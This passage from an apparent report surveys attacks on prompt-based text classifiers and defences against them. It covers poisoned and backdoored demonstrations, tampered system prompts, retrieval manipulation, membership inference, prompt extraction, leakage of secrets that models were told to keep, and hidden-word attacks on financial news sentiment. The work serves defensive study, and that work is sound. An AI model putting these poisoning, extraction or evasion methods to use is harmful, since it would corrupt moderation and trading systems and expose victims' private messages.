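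*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published 2025) describes an attack called ICLPoison, which assumes a more realistic attacker. This attacker can edit part of the dataset that supplies the demonstrations but doesn't know the classifier's model, its prompt template or the texts it will judge. The attacker uses a freely available model to find changes that disturb that model's internal processing, then makes up to five small changes to each example without altering the labels.

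The researchers altered the whole set of examples and then drew five at random for each prompt. This table gives accuracy with the original examples, with randomly assigned labels, and with the most damaging kind of alteration.

| Model | Task | Original | Random labels | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Film-review sentiment | 88.6% | 82.1% | 18.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | News topics | 73.2% | 57.0% | 11.9% |
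| Llama 2 7B | Sentiment of poems | 62.9% | 51.4% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4 | Film-review sentiment | 95.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | News topics | 90.4% | 87.3% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4 | Sentiment of poems | 72.4% | 63.8% | 56.7% |

The Llama results are strange because they are worse than guessing. Guessing between the two film-review labels would give about 50% accuracy, but Llama scored 18.5%. Its accuracy on news, which has four topics, was also below chance. One possible explanation is that the altered examples often made the model produce something other than a permitted label. If so, the attack might reduce accuracy much less in software that considers only the permitted labels.

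GPT-4 was far less affected, though its error rate on film reviews still rose from about 5% to 18.5%. The attacker had no access to GPT-4's internals and had to prepare the examples on Llama 2, so the effect may have been smaller partly because the two models differ.

Few attackers could alter a whole dataset. When the researchers altered a random 10% of the film-review examples, Llama's accuracy fell by more than 7 points, and when they altered 20%, it fell by about 15. Drops this large would be serious for an operator, but they would also show up in routine accuracy tests.

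### A trigger that works only on chosen posts

A backdoor is harder to notice because the classifier still does well on ordinary posts. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, created backdoors using only correctly labelled demonstrations. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call this kind of tampering "clean label". Their review covers only attacks on training and fine-tuning, but the term fits prompts too.

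In the method, called ICLAttack, the attacker links a phrase to one of the labels. Suppose a few of the news site's "acceptable" demonstrations contain the same unusual phrase and none of the "toxic" ones do. Every label is correct, so a moderator who checks the labels will find no errors. But the model may associate the phrase with "acceptable" and give that label to a toxic comment that contains it.

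Zhao, Jia and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls how the operator builds the prompt, while users can only submit texts. They tested open models with 1.3 billion to 180 billion weights on film-review sentiment, news topics and OLID, a set of tweets labelled as offensive or not. On Meta's OPT models, texts with the trigger received the attacker's label 95.0% of the time on average. On the tweets, the attack using planted examples succeeded every time with all five OPT models listed, and accuracy on ordinary tweets changed by at most about one percentage point. However, these classifiers were weak, with an accuracy of 72% to 77% before the attack.

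In a second version, the trigger is part of the prompt template. The attacker changes the wording around some of the demonstrations and later uses the same wording around the test text, so the post itself doesn't need to contain a trigger. A supplier of ready-made prompts could do this, but an ordinary poster couldn't.

An operator who reruns a fixed set of test posts after every change to the pool could catch the damage from ICLPoison but would probably miss a backdoor, because none of the test posts would contain the trigger.

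Later tests suggest that such backdoors work poorly on some commercial models. In *ICLShield*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) repeated ICLAttack on film reviews and tested a defence that adds clean examples to the prompt. The table gives accuracy on ordinary reviews and the backdoor's success rate before and after the defence.

| Model | Accuracy | Backdoor success | Accuracy, defended | Backdoor success, defended |
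|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 87.6% | 100.0% | 68.6% | 76.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.6% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 47.6% | 94.4% | 17.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.4% | 6.9% | 97.8% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.4% | 7.2% | 98.3% | 3.9% |

Some of GPT-4o's 7.2% will be ordinary mistakes. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the backdoor always worked on OPT-66B, the largest of the open models in the table. Training to follow instructions, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o have had, may matter more. Yu and colleagues found that swapping the labels of demonstrations was less effective against models with this training.

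That protection would also make it harder for an honest operator to teach the model an unusual rule, because the model would give less weight to its demonstrations.

Ren and colleagues offer a theory of why sound examples help. They suppose that the model picks up both the real task and the backdoor from a poisoned prompt, and that the label depends on which of them the demonstrations favour. If $R$ is the strength of the real task relative to the backdoor, then the probability that the backdoor succeeds is at most

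$$\frac{1}{1 + R}, \qquad \text{with} \quad R \propto r_0 \, a^m \, b^n$$

Here $r_0$ is the model's initial preference for the real task over the backdoor, $m$ is the number of poisoned demonstrations and $n$ is the number of sound ones. Each poisoned demonstration multiplies $R$ by a factor $a$, normally below 1, and each sound one multiplies it by a factor $b$ of at least 1. As an invented example, suppose $R$ starts at 0.75, which limits the attack's success to 57%. If $b$ is 1.2, adding six sound demonstrations raises $R$ to about 2.24 and lowers the limit to 31%.

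The theory explains the effect of wrongly labelled examples better than that of correctly labelled ones. A correctly labelled example with a trigger fits the real task and the backdoor equally well, so $a$ should be close to 1 and the example should do little harm. Yet ICLAttack's correctly labelled examples did a great deal of harm to several models. The formula is a reasonable guide to why adding sound examples helps, but operators shouldn't use it to calculate how many they need to be safe.

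### Changing the instruction

*System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) compared altered examples with altered instructions. A system prompt is the standing text that a developer places before each user's input. In their threat model, an attacker can edit this text by exploiting a flaw in the application, compromising a software library it uses, or intercepting its traffic. The attacker can also publish an application that already contains a malicious prompt for people to install.

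The tasks included scoring the emotion of sentences from Google's GoEmotions dataset and classifying emails from Ling-Spam, a collection of spam and legitimate messages. The researchers tested altered instructions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three DeepSeek models, and rated the tampering highly effective on every task and model. When the instruction asked for higher scores, for example, the models gave inflated scores even to spam.

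In tests, false examples also affected how GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, classified emotion and spam, but mainly for texts related to the examples. The effect spread further when a model kept earlier exchanges in its context, because each distorted answer became another example. A moderation system that starts a new prompt for every post avoids this further spread.

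The study rates each attack's effectiveness on a scale and gives no percentages, so its results don't show how many spam emails would get through. In the emotion example, the researchers also told the model to use the examples as its criterion, so the effect may not come from the examples alone.

An operator can protect the instruction more easily than the pool of labelled examples. The instruction may be a few sentences long, and software can compare it with an approved copy before every run. The pool may hold thousands of texts and change every day. An attacker who can edit the system prompt may also be able to change other parts of the application, including the code that acts on the label.

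GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are the newest models in any of these experiments on altered demonstrations or instructions, and both are well over a year old. The success rates therefore describe older models, and an operator would have to test the model it currently uses.

### When the post selects its own examples

The illicit-promotion study used retrieval to pick demonstrations. Retrieval improves accuracy, but it also lets a post's writer influence which demonstrations the model receives. Even if nobody has tampered with the pool, a post that resembles harmless examples will tend to retrieve harmless examples, and a prompt filled with examples of one label can bias the answer. An operator can reduce this bias by retrieving a fixed number of examples for each label.

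If an attacker plants an example in the pool, retrieval places it mainly in the prompts for posts that resemble it. The example may appear in nearly all of those prompts, whereas drawing 32 demonstrations at random from 5,000 would put it in 0.64% of all prompts. Retrieval therefore suits an attacker who wants to protect one kind of advertisement. It also limits the harm to everyone else and makes the planted example less likely to be detected by an overall accuracy test.

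Yu and colleagues measured how retrieval affects robustness. They used LLaMA-2-7B with eight demonstrations on six classification tasks, and compared random selection with three retrieval methods. Their attack success rate is the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes. The figures are averages over the six tasks, and those for the three retrieval methods are given as a range.

| | Random selection | Retrieval |
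|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 79.9% | 81.4–83.2% |
| Attack success: altered test texts | 59.0% | 54.1–54.9% |
| Attack success: reworded demonstrations | 24.1% | 27.7–31.5% |
| Attack success: swapped labels | 88.8% | 88.9–91.2% |
| Attack success: swapped labels, second version | 59.8% | 53.0–56.4% |
| Attack success: half the pool replaced with unrelated texts | 4.0% | 4.8–6.4% |

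Retrieval helped against altered test texts, perhaps because similar examples help the model when typos or odd synonyms obscure the text. But it made reworded demonstrations more harmful, and the paper concludes that models can rely too heavily on retrieved demonstrations. With swapped labels, retrieval did slightly worse on average in one version and better in the other, though much of that improvement came from a single dataset of questions.

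Swapped labels did far more damage here than random labels did in the ICLPoison study, probably because an attacker chose which labels to change. Tests with random labelling errors are therefore a poor guide to the harm that deliberate tampering can do.

These experiments start with demonstrations the attacker has already altered, or with a pool full of unrelated texts. They don't measure how often an outsider could plant an example in the pool and have the software retrieve it for the intended post, which is the main risk for a platform.

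*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found a similar result with retrieved documents. It gave language models health questions, each with a retrieved document. Helpful documents led to more correct answers, while deliberately misleading ones often caused the models to fail almost completely, though the models resisted them better on questions about COVID-19. The study used documents, not labelled examples, so it only suggests how a model might treat a well-written demonstration with a false label.

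### Who can write to the pool

User reports are the source most exposed to tampering, because a report is a suggested label. If the software automatically adds reported posts to the pool, a group of users could fill the pool with harmless posts marked as toxic, which would raise the false positive rate on whatever subject they chose.

Having a moderator confirm each label removes most of the risk from false labels, but a clean-label backdoor doesn't need a false label. When someone reports a harmless post and a moderator clears it, the post can enter the pool correctly labelled "acceptable", with wording that an outsider chose. The outsider would still need several such posts to end up in the same prompts, which is much harder than in ICLAttack's tests, where the attacker built the prompt. The backdoor figures are therefore closer to what a dishonest supplier or employee could achieve than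 to what an ordinary poster could.

Moderator decisions on posts selected at random are safer, since an outsider can't easily get a post into the sample. But an attacker with a moderator's password, or a moderator with a grudge, can still change labels directly, and Yu and colleagues' results suggest that a few well-chosen labels could be enough.

The attacker assumed in ICLPoison is most realistic when the examples come from public datasets. Fendley and colleagues note that Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, hosts more than 100,000 public datasets. An operator who downloads an altered copy of a well-known dataset could use it for months, and so could a research team that copies examples from a public dataset to classify tweets about health.

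An attacker can tamper with the examples without access to the pool if a language model labels new posts and the software adds them to it. A post that misleads the model then becomes a wrongly labelled demonstration, which could cause errors on similar posts. Operators take this risk when they use the classifier's own verdicts as new examples.

A personal filter such as the one for Mastodon is less exposed to tampering when users supply their own examples, because a bad example then affects only one person's feed. Sharing those examples between users would remove that protection.

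### Protecting the pool

The easiest precaution is to keep a provenance record for every labelled example, stating who wrote the text, who or what labelled it, when it entered the pool and whether anyone has edited it since. The software can use these records to limit how many examples come from one account or one day, and if an account turns out to be malicious, the operator can delete everything it contributed. The records can't show that an example is sound. If the software also logs the examples in each prompt, the operator can find the verdicts that a bad example may have affected and judge those posts again. For a public dataset, the operator can use a digital fingerprint of the approved copy to detect any later change, but not tampering that happened before the approval.

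Automatic text filtering works less well than one might expect. The ICLPoison study measured perplexity, which rises when a language model gives the wording a low probability, to test whether a filter could detect altered examples. On film reviews, average perplexity was 5.5 for clean examples and 6.7 for those with words replaced by synonyms, a small gap compared with the reported variation. A threshold low enough to catch the altered examples would probably also remove many clean ones, and odd wording is common in social media posts anyway.

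Paraphrasing the examples worked better against some alterations. He, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite them before Llama 2 used them. On film reviews, this raised accuracy from 20.4% to 80.2% when the attacker had added stray text at the end. When the attacker had replaced words with synonyms, accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 52.1%, about the same as guessing, because a faithful paraphrase keeps much of the altered meaning. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.1% when the film-review examples were unaltered.

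Backdoors were harder to remove. Ren and colleagues tried ONION, which removes words that make a text less predictable, and back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back. On average, across several kinds of task, ONION lowered the attack's success rate by 3.5 percentage points and back-translation lowered it by 3.1. But on Llama 3, ONION raised the success rate from 47.6% to 60.1%.

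The ICLShield defence lowered the backdoor's success rate by 29.1 points on average in its own paper's tests. It adds clean examples to the prompt, half of them similar to the suspect demonstrations and half of them texts that the model already labels correctly with high confidence. On a small model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, the success rate fell from 92.2% to 36.0%. It fell to 43.9% with only similar examples and to 38.5% with only high-confidence ones. Randomly chosen clean examples also helped, but less.

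The defence reduced accuracy by widely varying amounts. Llama 3 lost 0.3 points on film reviews, but OPT-66B lost 19. On news topics, GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 69.1% to 51.9%, which would make most classifiers unusable. GPT-4o lost less than a point on either task, though it hardly needed the defence.

ICLShield also assumes access to examples that the attacker hasn't touched. That assumption is reasonable for someone who has downloaded a prompt template from a stranger but has trusted data of their own. If an operator's only pool is the tampered one, the added examples could be poisoned too, and choosing those most similar to the suspect demonstrations could bring in more poisoned examples. An operator with a trusted set might do better to use only that set.

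Yu and colleagues propose adding altered copies of sound examples to the pool, with their true labels, so that the software can retrieve them when a similar alteration appears in a test text. In judging whether one statement follows from another, this cut the average attack success rate from 74% to 63% with one retrieval method and from 88% to 59% with another, with no loss of accuracy. They tested it only against altered test texts, so it may not help against a tampered pool. They allowed only one version of each example in a prompt, because near-copies otherwise crowded out the other examples. This limit would also stop an outsider from filling a prompt with variations on one planted post.

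Voting offers a different kind of protection, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a bad example. The operator divides the pool into separate groups, builds one prompt from each group, and takes the majority verdict on each post. A planted example can affect only the prompt built from its own group. If $v_1$ prompts choose the winning label and $v_2$ choose the runner-up, then $s$ planted examples can't change the result as long as

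$$v_1 - v_2 > 2s$$

Suppose nine prompts, each using a separate group of labelled examples, vote eight to one. Three planted examples could at worst narrow the vote to five to four, without changing the verdict. A fourth could reverse it. This guarantee holds whatever the planted examples contain, provided that adding them doesn't move other examples between groups and that any retrieval searches each group separately.

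The guarantee covers only tampering with the pool. A manipulated post goes into all nine prompts and may mislead all of them, as may a bad instruction that the prompts share. Nine prompts also cost roughly nine times as much as one of the same length, and each has fewer examples to draw on. A platform could save money by voting only on posts where a wrong verdict would do serious harm. It could send posts that split the vote to a moderator, who would also have reason to check the examples in the prompts that gave the minority verdict.

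## What the classifier reveals about its examples

An outsider who can't change the labelled examples may still be able to find out what they are. The most useful examples for a moderation prompt are often ones that nobody outside the platform should see. A reported message may come from a private conversation, and an example of harassment may contain the victim's name, address or reply. The labels can be sensitive too, because a borderline post labelled "acceptable" shows where the platform draws a line that its published rules leave vague.

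Suppose someone sends a threat in a private message on a site that uses reported messages as demonstrations. If the sender could learn that the message was in the classifier's prompt, they would know the recipient had reported it. The sender already has the exact text and can easily guess its label.

### Was this message in the prompt?

*Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of this risk. It tested whether an attacker who sees only a model's answers, not its confidence scores, can tell if a given text is among the model's demonstrations. The attacker can send texts to a live system that uses the same demonstrations every time.

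The attack relies on the model being more confident in an answer that is already in its prompt. Confidence scores would show this directly. Without them, the attacker can push the model towards a wrong label and observe how much pushing it takes to change the answer. It tends to take more for a text whose correct label is in the prompt. This works even when the software accepts only a fixed set of labels.

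The researchers tested GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 on news topics, encyclopaedia entries and types of question. They repeated each test 500 times, each time with one text from the prompt and one from outside it, and scored the attacks by their advantage over guessing:

$$\text{Advantage} = 2 \times (\text{accuracy} - 0.5)$$

An attacker's advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. With one demonstration in the prompt, the advantage against LLaMA was over 0.95 on news and encyclopaedia entries, or more than 97% accuracy. Against GPT-3.5, it was over 0.60 on question types, or more than 80% accuracy. Asking the model whether it had seen the text gave an advantage of 0.75 against LLaMA on news but did little better than chance against GPT-3.5.

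Adding demonstrations made each one harder to detect, at least up to six. Those in the middle of the prompt were generally harder to detect than those at either end. But with a later version of GPT-3.5, demonstrations were easier to detect in longer prompts. With 16 demonstrations, the attack's advantage was 0.582 for the last one and 0.456 for the first, or 79% and 73% accuracy. Wen and colleagues suggest that the newer version was better at remembering long prompts. An operator therefore can't rely on a long prompt to make its examples hard to detect.

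Half the texts in these tests were in the prompt, which makes the attack look more useful for searching through many messages than it is. Suppose an attacker checks 1,000 messages, 16 of which are in the prompt, and is right 79% of the time both for those 16 and for the rest. The attack would find about 13 of the 16 but also wrongly pick about 207 others. The sender of a threat, though, has only one message to check and may already suspect the recipient. Going from 50% to 79% confidence could be enough for the sender to retaliate.

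Private messages may also be easier to detect than the public texts in these tests. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on encyclopaedia entries, its confidence rose for all such entries, and the attack's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 78.2%. They expect the attack to do better on texts the model was not trained on, which would include most private messages.

### Retrieval and newer models

If the software picks demonstrations at random from a large pool for each post, any given message appears in very few prompts, so an attacker usually has nothing to detect. Retrieving demonstrations similar to the post removes this protection, because someone who submits a copy of a message will probably cause the software to fetch the original from the pool.

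In *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) tested whether an attacker who has only a paraphrase of a text can tell if the original is in a model's pool of examples. They used small models that answer questions about documents. On news articles, one attack on a two-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma identified 26.5% of the texts in the pool while wrongly picking 1% of the others, but the same attack was weaker on a larger Gemma model. They say their methods could extend to classification, but they didn't test that.

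Larger models can also reveal what is in their prompts. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, audited GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B on a task with two labels. In about half the runs, they replaced one of 20 demonstrations with a string of random characters, then tried to tell from the label whether the string was there. They succeeded essentially every time, even with secrecy measures in the prompt and GPT-5 checking each answer for leaks. GPT-5 had only an ordinary label to check, but the choice between two labels was enough to show whether the string was present. The test was a deliberate worst case, since a random string is far easier to recognise than an ordinary message.

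Telling a model to keep something secret may make it easier to discover. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a confidential number and asked them to do unrelated tasks. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number, but a small model trained on their answers to those tasks recovered four-digit numbers from Claude Opus 4.6 82% of the time. Two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing when the number had four digits.

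The researchers attribute this to the model avoiding the number it has to protect, which leaves a noticeable gap in its other output. They recovered 5% of the digits from Claude Opus 4.6 when it had a one-line secrecy instruction, which is worse than guessing, and 64% when it had a detailed policy. A classifier that returns one label gives an attacker much less information than these free-text answers, and nobody seems to have repeated the test by Wen and colleagues on a moderation prompt with a 2026 model. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that a stern confidentiality instruction helps.

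### What a leaked prompt is worth

Prompt extraction can recover text the attacker has never seen, whereas membership inference can only confirm that a text the attacker already has is in the prompt. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) defines extraction as getting the model to return its prompt verbatim. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) found that simple text requests often did this across 11 models. *Just Ask* (2026) reports success with all 41 models it tested, but it scores many of the results by how well repeated extractions agree, which is weaker evidence than a match with the original prompt.

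A classifier can't print its prompt if the software accepts only "toxic" or "acceptable", but it can if the model also writes a reason that the platform shows to users. The Mastodon filter's best prompt had the model write a reason before each label, so an operator who copied it would need to hide the reasons from users. A platform legally required to explain its decisions could write the explanation from its published rules instead.

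The prompt template is probably the least useful part to someone trying to evade the filter, because a forged layout can work without matching the real one. The instruction and demonstrations would be more useful, because a written definition shows what it leaves out, and labeled borderline posts show a seller how far an advertisement can go before the filter blocks it.

The whole prompt would be even more useful, because an outsider with access to the same model could copy the classifier and refine drafts on it in private.

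An operator can reduce the value of leaked rules by rewriting them, but nothing comparable will undo the leak of a victim's message.

### Hiding one example in a noisy vote

When a label is chosen by a vote across prompts built from separate groups of examples, each example can change at most one vote. This limits the effect of planted examples and can also help conceal genuine ones. In *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023) add random noise to each label's vote count and return the label with the highest noisy count.

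Suppose ten prompts produce eight votes for "toxic" and two for "acceptable", and removing one reported message would change the split to seven and three. If the noise added to each count has a standard deviation of 2, the answer is "toxic" 98% of the time with the message and 92% without it, so seeing "toxic" reveals little about whether the message was included. The answer "acceptable" reveals more, because it is about 4.6 times as likely without the message.

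Differential privacy sets a limit on ratios like this one. A randomised method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two sets of examples $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set of possible outputs $E$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), or privacy budget, limits how much one example can affect the probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. If both are zero, the answers reveal nothing about any single example. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7 when $\varepsilon$ is 1, about 20 when it is 3, and nearly 3,000 when it is 8.

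For the sender of the threat, this limits how certain the answers can make them. If they start with an even chance and $\delta$ is negligible, their confidence that the message is in the pool can rise to at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The ceiling is 73% for an $\varepsilon$ of 1, 95% for 3 and 99.97% for 8. Real attacks may fall well short of these ceilings, but an $\varepsilon$ of 8 guarantees very little on its own.

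Wu and colleagues measured the cost in accuracy with a small version of GPT-3, using ten prompts with four demonstrations each.

| Task | No demonstrations | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 3$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | Vote without noise | One ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 86.6% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 91.9% |
| Product-review sentiment | 93.8% | 93.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
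| News topics | 52.6% | 75.5% | 81.0% | 81.9% | 82.2% | 68.8% |
| Question types | 23.0% | 24.5% | 26.4% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 27.0% |

With an $\varepsilon$ of 3, the noise lowered performance by at most 1.2 percentage points. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, it lowered performance by less than two points on three of the tasks but by 6.7 points on news topics.

The comparison with an ordinary prompt favors the method, because that prompt had four demonstrations while the vote drew on 40. Choi and colleagues divided 20 demonstrations into ten pairs and found that voting remained less accurate than an ordinary prompt even when the privacy budget was so high that the noise hardly mattered. Splitting the examples therefore lowers accuracy by itself. *Private PoEtry* (2026) combines the model's label probabilities instead of counting votes, which preserves more information from each prompt. It reports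 an average gain of 30 points over earlier private methods in text classification with only four examples.

The number of answers is a bigger problem for a platform. The budgets in the table cover 10,000 answers, which a large platform could use up in minutes. To cover more answers, the operator has to add more noise, replace the examples, or accept a weaker guarantee.

Another approach is to protect the examples once, before the classifier uses them. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation* (2023) has a model write synthetic demonstrations from private ones under a differential privacy guarantee. The classifier can then judge any number of posts without further privacy loss. *Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference* (2026) instead builds a differentially private store of examples, and reports an average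 accuracy loss of 2.6% across seven classification datasets at $\varepsilon = 5$.

Synthetic examples aren't always usable, however. When Wen and colleagues applied the 2023 method to a single private example, it produced garbled text that would be of little use to a classifier.

Differential privacy protects individual examples, but not the instruction or a rule that many examples share. It also doesn't hide the examples from the supplier of a rented model, who receives them with every post.

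### When the risk is small

The attacks described here depend on quick answers to texts the attacker chooses, and most need many answers. A commenter who finds out the next day that a post was removed learns much less, because a human moderator or another filter may have removed it, and the demonstrations may have changed since. Repeating the test would take many suspicious posts, which could get the account banned. For a site that reveals only delayed removals, differential privacy is probably not worth its drawbacks.

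The risk is much higher for a moderation service that returns a label and score within seconds, especially if it retrieves examples from its customers' abuse reports. Such a service could stop returning scores, limit repeated submissions of similar texts and keep each customer's reports out of other customers' prompts. Voting without noise may also help. In the retrieval tests by Kulkarni and colleagues, combining answers from several prompts cut the share of texts an attacker could identify by up to a factor of five, measured at a low rate of false accusations.

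An operator can avoid most of the problem by using public posts or examples written by its staff. Judging by the Mastodon results, this may reduce accuracy only slightly in a filter that just separates harmful posts from harmless ones, but more in one that also identifies the kind of harm.

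## Sentiment analysis in public health and finance

Organisations often combine the sentiment labels of many texts before acting on them, whereas a moderation filter acts on each post separately. A health agency might track the percentage of tweets about a new virus that are negative and alert its press office when that percentage jumps. An investment fund might average the sentiment scores of a day's headlines about a company and use the result to decide whether to buy or sell the company's shares.

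An attacker trying to shift average sentiment can exploit errors on any items and can fail on most of them, whereas someone advertising counterfeit pills needs one particular post to get the wrong label. A small shift is enough if the average is already close to the level that triggers an alert or a trade.

### How errors add up

Suppose the health agency's classifier detects negative tweets with recall $r$ and a false positive rate of $f$. If $p$ is the true share of negative tweets, the agency will see a share of

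$$q = rp + f(1 - p)$$

Suppose 20% of tweets are negative and the agency's classifier has 85% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The classifier would label 21% of tweets negative. If an attack raised the false positive rate to 10%, that share would rise to 25%, although nobody's opinion had changed. Accuracy would fall only from 93% to 89%, but the increase would trigger an alert set at 24%.

Errors can also cancel out in the total. If recall fell to 60% while the false positive rate rose to 11.25%, accuracy would drop to 83%, but the agency's total would still be 21%. A test of sentiment manipulation therefore has to measure the effect on the total as well as on individual labels.

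### Health tweets and altered demonstrations

In *From Theory to Practice*, Jhuma and Faisal (2025) set out to test demonstration poisoning on tweets about human metapneumovirus, a respiratory virus. They planned to use Zephyr-7B-β, an open model with seven billion weights, to label each tweet positive, negative or neutral, given five randomly chosen demonstrations.

The study altered the demonstrations but not the test tweets. A program randomly applied one of three options to each demonstration: replacing some words with synonyms, changing "is" to "is not", or leaving the text unchanged. All demonstrations kept their original labels. The study reports that this changed 67% of the classifier's answers and concludes that in-context learning is fragile.

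However, accuracy rose from 33.4% with the original demonstrations to 36.9% with the altered ones. A changed answer can be a right one that becomes wrong, a wrong one that becomes right, or a wrong one that becomes a different wrong one. If $l$, $g$ and $w$ are the shares of tweets in these groups, then

$$\text{labels changed} = l + g + w \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = g - l$$

Here the first figure is 67.4% and the second is +3.5 percentage points, so slightly more answers improved than got worse.

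The low starting accuracy is a more serious problem. Random guessing among three labels would be right 33.3% of the time, and two independent rounds of guessing would disagree on 66.7% of tweets. Both figures are very close to the study's. According to the paper, a placeholder function simulated the model's predictions "for demonstration purposes" and could later be replaced with real calls to Zephyr. If the published results came from that function, they provide no evidence about Zephyr or ICL.

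The other scores fit this explanation. The share of changed labels among neutral tweets matches the overall share to four digits, while the shares for positive and negative tweets are exactly 100% and 50%, as one might expect if there were only a few of each. Nearly all the test tweets were therefore probably neutral. Random guessing on such a set would give an average F1 of about 16.7% across the three labels, and the study reports 16.8%. A program that always answered "neutral" would have been right almost every time.

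A working model of this size normally scores well above chance. In *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025), Qwen3 8B reached 74% accuracy on financial texts with three demonstrations. Tweets about a virus may be harder to classify, but that is unlikely to explain a score equal to guessing.

The defence results are no more convincing. Jhuma and Faisal used a spectral signature filter, which turns each example into a list of numbers, finds the direction in which the examples vary most, and removes those furthest along it. The filter flagged 874 of the 50,285 examples when the researchers had altered a quarter of the set, and the same number when they had altered all of it. With every example altered, more than 49,000 stayed in the set that the study calls clean.

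Accuracy after filtering was 46.7% at every level of poisoning, well above the 33.4% for unaltered demonstrations. The two figures can't be measuring the same thing. Where human labels were missing, the researchers scored Zephyr against its own predictions. They also report 100% accuracy for a conventional classifier trained on the filtered examples, but that could mean very little because almost all the tweets were neutral.

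A convincing test would run the real model on a few hundred tweets of each sentiment, labeled by people who hadn't seen its answers. It would also need to show that the unattacked classifier is more accurate than always picking the most common label. Because each prompt gets random demonstrations, some answers will change between runs even without an attack. The researchers could measure how often this happens by drawing a second set of unaltered demonstrations, and attribute only the changes beyond that level to the attack.

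Fendley and colleagues reviewed poisoning research and recorded how well each model did before and after the attack, how much data the attacker altered, whether the labels were still correct, and which defences the researchers tried. Correct labels matter here because changing "is" to "is not" can make a demonstration's label false. For a health agency, the test should also report the daily share of negative tweets, since that would set off an alert.

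### Headlines that software reads differently

The evidence from finance is better than that from public health, and traders have a clear reason to use sentiment labels. Kirtac and Germano (2024), in *Sentiment trading with large language models*, scored 965,375 US financial news articles, and their best model predicted stock returns with 74.4% accuracy. A simulated strategy based on its scores gained 355% in two years after transaction costs. Anyone who can influence such scores could also influence the trades based on them.

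Attempts to manipulate financial predictions through text predate the current models. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes a study in which quoting an influential tweet with one or two words changed could mislead models that predict share prices.

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) studied a whole trading system, which combined a price forecast with the sentiment of news headlines to trade ten large US stocks. In a 14-month simulation starting in February 2024 with $1 million, the system gained 7.9% using prices alone and 19.2% when it also used sentiment scores from FinBERT, a version of BERT adapted to financial text.

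The attacker could alter headlines about one stock on one day in two ways that a human reader wouldn't notice. One method replaced letters in the company's name with look-alikes, so the software failed to match the headline to the stock. The other added negative words that a web browser doesn't display. The researchers tried each method on every stock and every day with news.

The table shows the effect on five of the ten models tested. The last two columns give the average change in the 14-month return, in either direction, from altering one stock's headlines on one day.

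| Model | Headlines matched to the right company | Sentiment reversed by hidden words | Change in return, altered names | Change in return, hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% → 88.4% | 40.0% | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% → 50.0% | 43.0% | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.4% → 14.1% | 46.0% | 3.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.3% → 12.1% | 86.0% | 3.8 points | 3.9 points |
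| FinBERT | 90.0% → 0.9% | 65.6% | 4.5 points | 3.2 points |

FinBERT is a fine-tuned classifier, so the other rows are more relevant to prompt-based classifiers. The prompts had an instruction but no demonstrations, and the tests date from mid-2025. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often recognised the look-alike letters and read the name correctly. GPT-5 did this much less reliably, so newer models aren't necessarily safer.

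For GPT-4o mini, the hidden words reversed 46% of the labels but changed the average score by only +0.02. About as many labels must have moved up as down, which is odd because the hidden words were always negative. Here too, the number of changed labels was a poor guide to the change in the average.

### Nine headlines or three thousand

The study lists FinBERT's scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, for nine headlines about the chipmaker Nvidia on 1 August 2024. The scores averaged 0.50 before the attack and −0.89 after it added hidden words to all nine headlines.

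If the attacker had altered only the three headlines whose scores fell most, the day's average score would have fallen by $5.36/n$, where 5.36 is the total drop in those three scores and $n$ is the number of headlines that day.

| Headlines that day | Average before | Average with three altered |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.499 | −0.096 |
| 3,000 | 0.499 | 0.498 |

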